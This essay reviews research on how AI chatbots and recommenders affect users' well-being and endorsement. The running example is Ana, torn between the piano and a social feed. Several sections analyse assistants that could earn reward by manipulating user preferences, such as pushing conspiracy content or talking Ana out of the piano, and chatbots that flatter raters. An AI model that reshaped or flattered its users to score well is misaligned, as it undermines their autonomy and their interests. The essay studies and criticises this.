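Ratings from a first conversation can also overstate how much people will like a chatbot once they know it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how far a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that they could add or subtract in different amounts. Adding it made the chatbot joke, claim to have feelings and talk about itself, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal.

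The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to a version once and answered questions again a month later. Some participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and the others discussed British policy.

The trial was designed to separate liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. Psychologists distinguish the two because people sometimes keep wanting things they enjoy less and less, as in some addictions.

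After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold. The relationship-seeking versions never had a clear lead in helpfulness.

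Signs of wanting, by contrast, increased. The sadness participants reported when their conversations ended rose by an average of 1.92 points a week. It rose faster among people with the warmer versions, who also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, participants felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it, and this decline was also faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement fades in good human relationships too while attachment grows, but they are worried because attachment grew here without a growing sense of being understood.

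The rise in sadness came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of it may have been the ordinary sadness of ending a routine. The trial also scheduled the daily conversations, so attendance isn't evidence that people wanted to have them.

People can enjoy something less without endorsing it less, as with Ana's scales. By the fourth week, one participant might have found the chatbot less engaging but more worth keeping, while another might have enjoyed every session but thought the whole thing a waste of time. Ratings of engagement and likeability cannot distinguish these people. The trial is therefore good evidence that early approval differs from later approval. It is also some evidence that wanting differs from benefit, because Kirk and colleagues found no discernible gain in psychological or social health after four weeks.

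The study also gives a reason to expect developers to make their chatbots warmer, since participants liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and scores rose by almost a point a year. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with slightly more than a quarter of the full amount of relationship-seeking added. We would expect this if developers were following users' ratings, but the trend alone does not show why they made these changes.

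### What people click on and what they ask for

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compares choices with statements more directly. Twenty American social media users aged 18 to 24 each had one minute to scroll through an imitation news feed of eight posts, engaging with them as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

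Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, which the researchers identified partly from a service that rates news outlets' trustworthiness. Their engagement showed no such preference. One participant recalled liking a single post about a conspiracy theory and then getting many similar posts, which they had not wanted.

The study cannot show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had it and screened out four who didn't. Participants counted as having the gap if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that category no more than one coin. The procedure may also have widened the gap, because participants had a time limit and were told to engage instinctively in the first task, but could deliberate in the second. Ana's Wednesday nights and Sundays differ in a similar way, but her choices on a slow Saturday might be closer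 to what she says she wants.

In interviews, the same people built a feed from 15 posts for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. They put trustworthy sources near the top and included about as much political variety as the engagement ranking. Designing for someone else reduces the temptation to make oneself look good, but participants were judging what a stranger ought to see, and some of them might choose differently for themselves.

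Ranking by engagement changes which sources people see on real platforms too. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares the first ten tweets in timelines ranked by engagement with the first ten in chronological order. Elon Musk's account appeared 1,236 more times in the engagement timelines, while Reuters appeared 518 fewer times and the *New York Times* 394 fewer. These counts show what the ranking promoted. Researchers have to ask readers whether it served their stated wishes, because someone who follows Reuters for breaking news and Musk for amusement might be content with either timeline.

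### Following advice without lasting benefit

The comparisons between clicks and coins don't show which feed would leave a person better off. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, measured well-being more directly in a trial. The trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), recruited 2,302 British adults in July 2025. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about their hobbies or interests.

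Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies to the control group, and 59.5 per cent of that group said they had followed them. People were no less likely to follow advice with serious consequences than trivial advice. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

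The researchers combined answers to ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower (by 0.09) than the control group. At follow-up the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. About 6 to 8 per cent of people showed clinically meaningful worsening on short measures of depression or anxiety, but the rates were similar in every group.

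People who followed the advice reported better well-being at follow-up than people who didn't. The same was true in the control group, where the estimated advantage was even larger, so the difference doesn't show that the advice worked. Someone who is ready to change their life may both follow suggestions and feel better three weeks later, whatever the suggestions are.

Chatting about a hobby is pleasant, so personal advice could have helped people a little and still done no better than the hobby conversations. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how either kind of conversation compares with none. A general score may also miss a specific benefit. If someone finally booked a medical appointment because GPT-4o suggested it, the result might not appear in their mood or sleep for months.

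This study comes closer than the others to comparing endorsement with benefit. Following advice for two weeks is a stronger sign of endorsement than clicking on a post, and the intentions people stated right after the conversation predicted whether they followed the advice. But people also follow advice because it is easy, or because they have told a researcher they will. Nobody asked participants whether, after considering the alternatives, they judged the change worth making part of their lives.

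Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants to report what they had done. They also screened out harmful answers before participants saw them, a protection that ordinary chatbot users may not have. Their results concern one short conversation with one model and should not be generalized to people who consult a chatbot every day or people in a crisis.

### Strengths that no one measured

The questionnaires in the British advice trial covered depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, mood, satisfaction with life, social life and feelings about work. Someone whose objective list includes health and friendship can take the lack of improvement as modest evidence that those goods did not improve, since people who sleep badly or feel isolated usually know it. The questionnaires provide much less evidence about natural strengths, because they do not measure what a person has learned to do.

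Suppose Ana asks a chatbot about her evenings. It might help her plan her practice, and she would spend three weeks struggling with a fugue slightly too hard for her, or it might suggest a relaxing playlist. Her well-being score could be the same either way, or lower after the fugue, so a researcher using only the questionnaires would report no difference or recommend the playlist. But Hurka's theory implies that the fugue would be better for her, and so does Robb's if she endorses the struggle.

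The Claude study deliberately leaves out strengths. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill is disempowering only when a person needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. For example, someone who has GPS is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. Few perfectionists would object to that loss, but they would worry about a gifted composer who lets an AI write all her music. If she knows what she is doing, judges by her own values that finished pieces matter more than composing them, and acts accordingly, she is not disempowered by the study's standard, even if her ability to compose is fading.

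The news feed study comes a little closer to measuring an objective good, since accurate information can lead to knowledge. But Kim and colleagues rated the sources of the posts and did not test what readers learned, and a reader can scroll past an excellent article without learning anything from it.

To test the objectivist view more directly, researchers would first need to find out what each participant is good at. They could then randomly assign participants to different assistants for several months and retest them without AI help, to avoid mistaking the assistant's skill for the person's. They would also need to check whether participants autonomously endorse what they have been doing. None of the studies described here did all this.

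Such a trial could show which assistant helped people develop strengths they endorse, but not that developing them is what makes a life go well. If Ana finished the trial playing better, glad she had done the work and slightly less cheerful, a hedonist could accept all of this and still think she would have been better off with the playlist.

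## Learning from considered endorsement instead of immediate choice

To help people develop strengths they endorse, an assistant's developers have to find out what people endorse. They can ask users directly, or ask again once users know how things turned out. They can also interview people to help them work out what matters to them, or predict what people would say if they knew more and had longer to think. Each method is further removed than the last from what Ana did on Wednesday night, and gives the developer a larger part in producing the answer.

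### Asking users which desires to act on

Feeds mostly rank posts by predictions of what the user will do. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives a simplified version of the formula, which adds the probability of a like, 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share and 4 times the expected viewing time, then subtracts penalties for fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. Suppose Ana has a 20 per cent chance of liking a prank video, 10 per cent of commenting on it and 5 per cent of sharing it, and will probably watch half a minute of it. Counting time in minutes, the video scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 2 = 3. A piano lesson might score 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.85, so the feed would rank the prank above it.

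Brown argues that such predictions cannot show which of Ana's desires she wants to act on. This goes beyond the earlier point that behaviour doesn't separate preference from bias. A learner could know exactly how strongly the prank video attracted Ana and still not know whether she wanted it to attract her, because that depends on what Frankfurt calls second-order desires.

This conclusion is too strong if it covers all behaviour. Brown also describes an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their screen time that they could not easily override. Although they were not paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Setting a limit is behaviour too, and it is hard to explain unless people wanted some of their desires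 to influence them less. A learner could therefore give limits, unfollowed accounts and deleted apps more weight than viewing time. But these signals are rare, and they mostly show what a person wants less of. If Ana set a limit on the feed, a learner could not infer anything about the piano from it, and she might have set it out of guilt.

The platform could ask Ana what she wants in a short survey, and she might answer that she wants help with her playing. The platform would then re-rank her feed by adding a bonus to the score of every post that fits her answer. With a bonus of 1, the piano lesson scores 2.85 and still comes second, but with a bonus of 2 it comes first. The company chooses the size of the bonus, and it may lose viewing time by choosing a large one.

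More ambitious designs would take that choice away from the company. Francis Fukuyama has proposed "middleware", independent services that users could add to their accounts to rank posts by different rules. Other researchers want recommenders that users can talk to, so Ana could say she likes the prank videos but not after ten o'clock. Brown acknowledges that people often ignore the controls they already have, but that finding concerns buttons such as "see fewer posts like this". People may be more willing to talk to a recommender, though that would need testing.

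How a question is asked can also change the answer. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review decades of research in which people's expressed preferences depended on whether researchers asked them to choose, rate or price the options, and on how researchers framed those options. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Ana would probably answer differently if a survey asked whether she would like to "waste less time" than if it asked whether she would like "less entertainment".

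A feed that offers only what people ask for can also keep them from discovering things about themselves. Brown recounts the case of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who began to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending lesbian storylines and playlists, which she probably would not have requested. Brown suggests that a recommender could tell users which groups' tastes theirs resemble and ask whether they want more of the same. The explanation would have to be accurate, though. In one of Brown's hypothetical cases, a progressive Muslim woman is shown posts aimed at conservative Muslims because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative Muslim and distances herself from her family.

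### Feedback after the consequences are known

When Ana answers a survey, she is guessing how she will feel about posts she has not yet seen. Developers can reduce the guesswork by waiting until she has seen the results before asking her. Suppose an assistant drafts two letters to the piano teacher Ana has quarrelled with, one blunt and one conciliatory. That evening she would score the blunt letter 5 and the conciliatory one 3. Three weeks later, when the teacher is no longer speaking to her, she would score them 2 and 4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that she prefers the blunt letter is 0.88 from the evening scores and 0.12 from the later ones. A reward model trained on the later scores would therefore favour the conciliatory letter instead of the blunt one, with no change to the training method.

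Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that ordinary chatbot training is already retrospective in a limited way, since raters compare answers after reading them. But a rater who has just read a letter doesn't know how the teacher will take it. The effects of clickbait also emerge after the click, as disappointed users gradually stop trusting the recommendations. A recommender that maximises the value of the next click will choose clickbait every time, but planning further ahead creates an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

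Ana sent only the blunt letter, so her score for the other is a guess about how the teacher would have responded. Her score for the blunt letter may also partly reflect luck, because the teacher might have forgiven it in a better week. A developer could address both problems by randomly assigning different drafts to many users and comparing how they felt later. That would show which kind of letter people regret less on average, but not which one Ana would have regretted less.

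Later judgements are also biased. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments, going back to the 1950s, in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected one less. Later research found that this happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, which is when a developer would most want hindsight. The people who answer after three weeks may also differ from those who have stopped using the assistant. Some consequences take much longer than three weeks to appear. For example, if Ana gives up practising, she may not miss it until she is fifty.

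### Moral graph elicitation

Surveys and later ratings don't reveal why someone approves of something, and a system needs those reasons to handle new situations. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed a method for collecting reasons and working out which ones people consider wiser. They tested it on 500 Americans recruited to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation.

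They take their definition of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value is a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that is not merely a means to something else. If you are picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you need one that is open, but you may also look for one quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion expresses something you care about for its own sake. The method, moral graph elicitation, has five stages:

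1. The participant picks one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The last asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.
2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what the participant thinks a good reply should take into account. If the participant answers with a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan protects. It may also ask about a time when the participant acted on the value, or about someone they admire.
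3. GPT-4 turns the conversation into a "values card", a title with a short list of the things a person with this value pays attention to. The participant edits the card until satisfied with it. The researchers merge cards that express the same value.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which an imaginary person moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser, with "not sure" as an option.
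5. Where a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one and label it with the kind of situation it applies to. The values and arrows form the moral graph.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a situation if someone who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second, either because the first clarifies what the second was about or because it balances the second against something else that matters. For example, someone who values honesty might come to value respect for the listener, and then know when honesty should give way to tact.

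Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, to find the best value for a situation. An arrow counts for more when it comes from a value that many arrows point to. In a simplified version, each value starts with 1 point and passes 85 per cent of its total along its arrow. Suppose three values point to A, A points to D, and two other values point to E. Then A has 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55 points, D has 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02, and E has 2.7. D ranks first because it improves on a value that itself improves on three others, whereas counting arrows alone would rank it last of the three.

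Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 per cent arrived at a card. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows between them, with only one small loop in which each value was ranked wiser than the next. About 89 per cent felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph. People whose first message sounded ideological were as likely as anyone else to say that their cards expressed what they cared about.

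These are good results for a first trial, and they suggest that people can state their reasons more precisely than a thumbs-up allows. They are weaker evidence that the values favoured in the graph are wiser. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each story present the change as a gain in wisdom, so a participant who agrees may have recognised good moral reasoning or enjoyed a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. An obvious test would be to write equally persuasive stories in the opposite direction and see which arrows participants still support.

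Two other findings need similar care. When participants chose which cards to apply to their question, they picked cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent of the time). The researchers take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. But they had selected the cards on display partly for their similarity to the participant's own value, so most were likely to appeal. The researchers also looked for signs that the values of people with relevant experience rise to the top. Among the 60 conversations in which the participant had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy", which appeared in 22 per cent. Its PageRank position improved as more people took part, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. The researchers hoped for this pattern, but it concerns only one value and one question.

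They also ran two deliberations on Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's statements, to compare their method with one Anthropic had used earlier to gather principles from the public. Participants rated moral graph elicitation higher on every question the researchers thought relevant to its legitimacy. A personal interview may be more satisfying than voting on strangers' comments, regardless of the values it produces.

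To train a chatbot, a developer would look up the best value for the situation and have people or a model rate each answer by how well it follows the card. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet done this when they published, so they could not say whether users would prefer the resulting chatbot. Their graph records which values a representative group of Americans thinks wise for a chatbot to use. That may be good general guidance for advising people on their free time, but it doesn't show whether Ana endorses playing the piano. The interview could help with that if an assistant conducted it with her alone. Asked about an evening of practice she was proud of, she might realize that she had been listening for the moment when two voices in a fugue separate, and had not thought about reaching the next grade. Knowing this would help the assistant choose her next piece.

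### Thick models of value

The same researchers later argued for this approach more generally, as part of a larger group, in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares three ways of representing what people care about. Preference models omit people's reasons. Written principles can include reasons, but nothing restricts what people write in them, so they can also include slogans and wishes too vague to apply, such as "The AI should be fun". The researchers favour "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should have.

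Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of restriction. A developer can require that a value concern something people see as part of living well, as the values cards do. A developer can require that it come from real situations or practices, so that a passing trend doesn't count as a norm. A developer can also accept only values that remain useful across many people and settings, as honesty does, or accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for instance by addressing something the old one overlooked. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with their health, and an assistant finds out that they want vitality and joy, so it doesn't try to prolong their life at any cost.

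They want this structure to survive as information passes between institutions. A user's wish for connection with friends becomes engagement for the recommender, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for investors. At each step, someone can improve the new measure without helping the user connect with friends. If the description of the original value were kept at every step, a regulator could at least ask whether users were seeing more of their friends.

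It is less clear whether these restrictions can separate a value from a habit. The feed could pass the test even if scrolling is not part of anyone's idea of living well, because Ana could honestly write a card about "moments when I laugh at something silly and stop planning tomorrow", which sounds like a value. No format for writing values down can show whether the feed actually gives her those moments in the evenings. Edelman and colleagues also concede that their approach is still mostly theoretical and that few working systems use it. Their leading example is moral graph elicitation, which three of them devised, so the larger programme adds little independent evidence for that method.

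Edelman and colleagues apply their criticism of written principles to the documents developers use to describe how their models should behave, including Anthropic's constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec. In their example, a chatbot has been instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could help by supplying the answers, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the ideas, and the instruction to be "helpful" doesn't specify which.

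An instruction about endorsement would leave similar room for interpretation. Suppose a developer told a chatbot to permit only the kinds of reliance that users would endorse on reflection, and Ana asks it for the fingering of a difficult passage. She might endorse getting the answer at once because she wants to spend her evening on the sound, or she might be glad a year from now that the chatbot made her work it out. The instruction doesn't specify how long she should reflect or what she would know by then, so the chatbot has to make assumptions about both. Its developer could reduce the guesswork by having it ask her once which parts of playing she wants to learn to do herself.

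This looseness also has an advantage, because a general instruction covers cases that nobody thought to list. A values card, too, is text that a language model has to interpret. Its list of things to attend to narrows the possible readings considerably, but a card differs from a well-drafted principle only in degree.

### Predicting what people would endorse

Developers can't interview every user about every decision, but they could carefully interview a few thousand people when they are rested and well informed, then train a model to predict those people's considered judgements from their clicks and messages. The model could then use the same kind of data to predict what other users would endorse. It might predict that Ana would endorse spending five evenings out of ten at the piano, even though she has never given a number. She could correct the prediction, and the developer could interview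 her and others like her to check how often the predictions were right.

Developers can make that check only under conditions they can create for people. They can give Ana a free afternoon and a frank assessment of her playing, and then ask her. But they cannot check a prediction about what she would say with complete knowledge of every life open to her, because they cannot give her that knowledge.

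Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is the most extreme version of this idea and applies it to humanity as a whole. In the passage that Klingefjord and colleagues quote, our coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. A very capable system would use everything it could learn about people to work out how their wishes would develop under these improvements, and it would act where the improved wishes agree.

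Yudkowsky's formulation does not include a procedure for the calculation. Yudkowsky adds that the system should extrapolate our wishes in the way we would wish, but the system would already need a method of extrapolation to find out which method we would wish for. Sobel and Rosati argued that advisers with unlimited information may also lose touch with the people they advise. If the improved versions of two people still disagree about how to live, the proposal gives no guidance on that point.

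Klingefjord and colleagues object that the proposal treats people as black boxes. A system would observe their behaviour, simulate what they might want and act on the result, and if it went wrong, no one could trace the mistake. In a moral graph, anyone can look up which value a chatbot used and who voted for it. However, a graph contains only the wisdom people already have. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a more capable AI could propose new values and arrows for people to check. The results would be only as good as the checking, and a system that could discover wiser values could probably also write very persuasive stories about worse ones.

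### When the system changes the person who endorses

All of these methods try to discover what a person endorses. But an assistant that talks to Ana every day will affect what she endorses, and if its developers reward it for her endorsement, it can earn the reward by changing her. Carroll and colleagues formally modeled this problem.

The standard model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a set of possible states of mind, written Θ. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, which scores the same events differently. The rule for what happens next now gives the probability of each new state of mind as well as each new situation, given the current ones and the system's action.

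In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100 points. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who values each further one at 100 points. If the system keeps showing them, the total is zero after two steps and 100 after three. Never showing him any is best by Bob's original preferences, while always showing them is best by the believer's. Carroll and colleagues call cases like this, where no course is best by both standards, normatively ambiguous, and they compare eight rules for deciding what to maximise in them.

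| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Holds people to views they may outgrow |
| Natural shifts | The one they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
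| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Still allows clickbait, and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

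Recommenders trained on clicks come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Training a chatbot on raters' comparisons resembles final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest this helps explain why chatbots flatter raters, since flattery improves a rater's opinion before the rater gives it. They class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward.

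Relying on a person's initial preferences can do harm, although it seems safe because the system gains nothing directly by changing them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him at it even after he comes to hate it, because the original Derek would have approved.

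### Teaching Ana to be content

Suppose an assistant could teach Ana to be content with the feed. For thirty evenings it suggests only the feed, and it often tells her that everyone needs to unwind and that few adults get much better at the piano. After the tenth evening, she no longer wishes she were playing. The assistant could instead leave her alone, help her practise on half of her evenings, or leave her habits as they are and filter out the dullest clips.

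Suppose that for the Ana we know, an evening at the piano is worth 2 points and an evening on the feed is worth −1. For the contented Ana, the piano is worth 0 and the feed 1. Filtering out the dull clips makes each evening on the feed worth a third of a point more to both of them, but only the contentment lessons change her preferences.

| What the assistant does for thirty evenings | Evenings on feed and piano | Judged by earlier Ana | Judged by contented Ana | Judged by Ana as she is at the end |
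|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 21 and 9 | −3 | 21 | −3 |
| Teaches her contentment | 30 and 0 | −30 | 30 | 30 |
| Helps her practise | 15 and 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Filters out dull clips | 21 and 9 | 4 | 28 | 4 |

The earlier Ana ranks the contentment lessons last and help with practice first. An assistant that follows this earlier judgement will not talk her out of playing the piano, but it will also disregard any later change of mind, however careful. If Ana decided after a week's thought that music no longer mattered to her, the assistant would go on scheduling practice, because an evening at the piano would still count for 2 points.

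If the assistant must maximise the verdict Ana gives at the end, the contentment lessons win by 30 points to 15. The assistant gets this score by making her a more generous judge. The rule allows this, and an assistant that could make her even easier to please would score higher still.

If each evening is judged by Ana's preferences at the time, the better option depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Over thirty evenings, the lessons lose 10 points and then gain 20, for a total of 10, while helping her practise gains 15. Over sixty evenings, the lessons total 40 and practice totals 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where a single irreversible influence is possible. If the long-run average reward after the influence is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always exert the influence. In Ana's case, the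 average is 1 point an evening once she is contented, compared with 0.5 if the assistant helps her practise.

Their rule of unambiguous desirability permits a course of action only if every version of Ana finds it at least as good as being left alone. This forbids the contentment lessons, since the earlier Ana scores them at −30 and being left alone at −3. It permits filtering out the dull clips, which both versions prefer to being left alone. But it also forbids helping her practise, because the contented Ana scores that at 15 and being left alone at 21. This is strange, since the contented Ana will never exist unless the assistant creates her. The rule covers everyone Ana could become under any course of action, so a version of her that only manipulation could produce can veto help that the actual Ana wants.

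We could relax the rule and consult only Ana as she is at the start and as she would be at the end of the proposed course of action. Helping her practise then passes, because she wants it at both times, and the contentment lessons still fail. This rule seems the best for her case, but it lets her earlier self veto every change. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. He might reject in advance the conversations he would later be grateful for.

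Adjusting the numbers won't solve this. Suppose Ana wants to play more only because her old teacher convinced her that resting is laziness, and the assistant is a counsellor helping her enjoy an evening off without guilt. Every figure in the table could stay the same, but many people would now think the contentment lessons did her good. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's example, where a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look welcome. The two versions of Ana's case differ in how the assistant changed her mind and whether what it told her was true, and neither is in the table.

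### Constraints on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will shape what people want, and they try to specify which ways of doing it are acceptable. In their framework, a system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints. The one closest to endorsement applies to τ, the whole course of events up to a time *T*. If θ_T is the person's state of mind at that time, and *D* measures their dissatisfaction when they look back, the reflective-endorsement constraint is

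*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would judge some readily available alternative to have been better.

Kanwal and Tran leave the exact measure open. For Ana, one option is the gap between what happened and the best of the four courses, as she judges them at the end. After being left alone, she thinks help with practice would have been 18 points better. After the filtering, the gap is 11. It is zero after help with practice, and also after the contentment lessons, because the contented Ana would change nothing. With a tolerance of 5, the constraint therefore rules out leaving Ana alone but allows the contentment lessons, which talk her out of the piano.

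On its own, then, the constraint has the same weakness as final reward, but Kanwal and Tran combine it with others. One of these, bounded influence, compares the person's preferences under the system with those they would have had under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. It limits the size of the gap at any time and the total over the period. If we measure Ana's preference by how much more the feed is worth to her than the piano, the lessons move it from −3 to 1. That is a gap of 4 on each of the last twenty evenings, or 80 in total. A designer who allowed a total of 20 would forbid the lessons.

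The same budget would also forbid many influences that people are glad of. A teacher who gives Ana a love of Bach may change her preferences just as much. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an educational system could be a human tutor, which would allow this kind of influence. They also admit that a no-intervention baseline is a poor standard when a person's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as with an addiction. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as normal development before measuring any departure from it.

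Their other constraints cover some of what remains. One prohibits making a person's factual beliefs less accurate. The assistant may not say that few adults get much better at the piano if that is false, but it may still repeat that everyone needs to switch off. Another requires a system that is unsure what someone wants to keep that person's options open. This counts against thirty evenings without practice, which would make it harder for Ana to return to the piano. But the constraint on inner coherence, which limits conflict between a person's impulses and their deeper values, does not protect her. Before the lessons, she was in conflict because she watched the feed while wishing she were playing. Afterwards, her values agree with her impulses, so by this measure she is better off.

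The conditions for autonomous endorsement suggest a more direct safeguard, because they concern how a judgement came about. The assistant could tell Ana in advance what change it intends and how it would bring it about, and go ahead only if she agrees. None of the eight rules uses her second-order preferences in this way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't explicitly represent preferences about being changed, and they think adding them could help to capture autonomy. Some good changes would still be hard to approve beforehand, since Ana can't fully know what it is like to love Bach until she does. But she could agree to try a month of lessons and decide at the end whether to continue. She probably wouldn't agree to thirty evenings of being told to switch off if the assistant explained that the purpose was to make her stop missing the piano.

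## Aiming at objective goods directly, and the objection from paternalism

Asking for Ana's consent limits what an assistant may do, but it doesn't give the assistant a goal. An objectivist would have it aim at what is good for her and use her choices and endorsements only as evidence of that. One attraction of this goal is that the assistant can't achieve it just by changing what she wants. Thirty evenings of being taught to love the feed wouldn't improve her playing, however contented she became.

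### Well-being as an alignment target

Gabriel thinks this target has several advantages. People disagree about well-being, but less than about which aims are rational, since most accept the same core elements. Measures based on capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, have won some acceptance across cultures. A system that served people's interests wouldn't help them harm themselves, and when serving a group, it would be less likely to harm some members for the sake of others.

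Gabriel's objections mostly concern other people. Stealing may be in someone's interest without being permissible, and a society may benefit from punishing an innocent scapegoat to prevent violence. Developers would also need rules for weighing one person's interests against another's, and would have to decide whether animals and future people count. The natural world may also have value apart from anyone's interests. Gabriel therefore prefers principles that combine a person's directions with objective limits, and wants a fair process for choosing those principles.

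None of this counts against an assistant that serves one adult and affects nobody else. If the piano is better for Ana and the neighbours don't mind, the case for steering her towards it is as strong as before.

Gabriel also draws a weaker conclusion, that AI should not act against human interests. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which he co-wrote, similarly holds that assistants should not harm their users' well-being, but leaves open whether they should try to raise it above a baseline. One evening on the feed hardly harms Ana, so an assistant that only has to avoid harm can open it. An assistant that has to promote her good could object almost every evening, because she could nearly always be doing something better. The difficulty with the weaker requirement is that ten years of evenings that each do little harm may add up to a serious loss.

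### Positive alignment

*Positive Alignment*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, argues that developers should do more than avoid harm. It compares AI safety to psychology in the twentieth century, when psychologists learned a lot about mental illness before they gave much attention to what makes lives go well. A chatbot can meet every safety rule and still flatter or distract its users. The paper proposes AI that remains safe while actively supporting flourishing in a "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored way". "Polycentric" means that many legitimate bodies would oversee these systems, rather than one company or government.

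The proposals cover each stage of development. When preparing training text, developers could add good advice and ethical writing from many cultures as well as remove toxic material. Later training could use long-running conversations, so that a model learns to return to earlier decisions. An assistant's memory could separate passing requests from long-term projects and give the projects priority. The paper presents these ideas as a research agenda, not a full solution.

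The paper rejects paternalism by distinguishing "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". Under consented guidance, users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals. But the paper also calls for models that will, when needed, resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. These positions are consistent only if stating a goal counts as authorising resistance. Ana, for example, said on Sunday that she wished she had played more, but she didn't ask anyone to keep her off the feed.

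### Scoring answers for flourishing

*Positive Alignment* distinguishes tests of a model's reasoning about values from measurements of how its users develop, and notes that current flourishing tests mostly score single answers. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-developed of these tests, the Flourishing AI Benchmark. The technology company Gloo directed the work.

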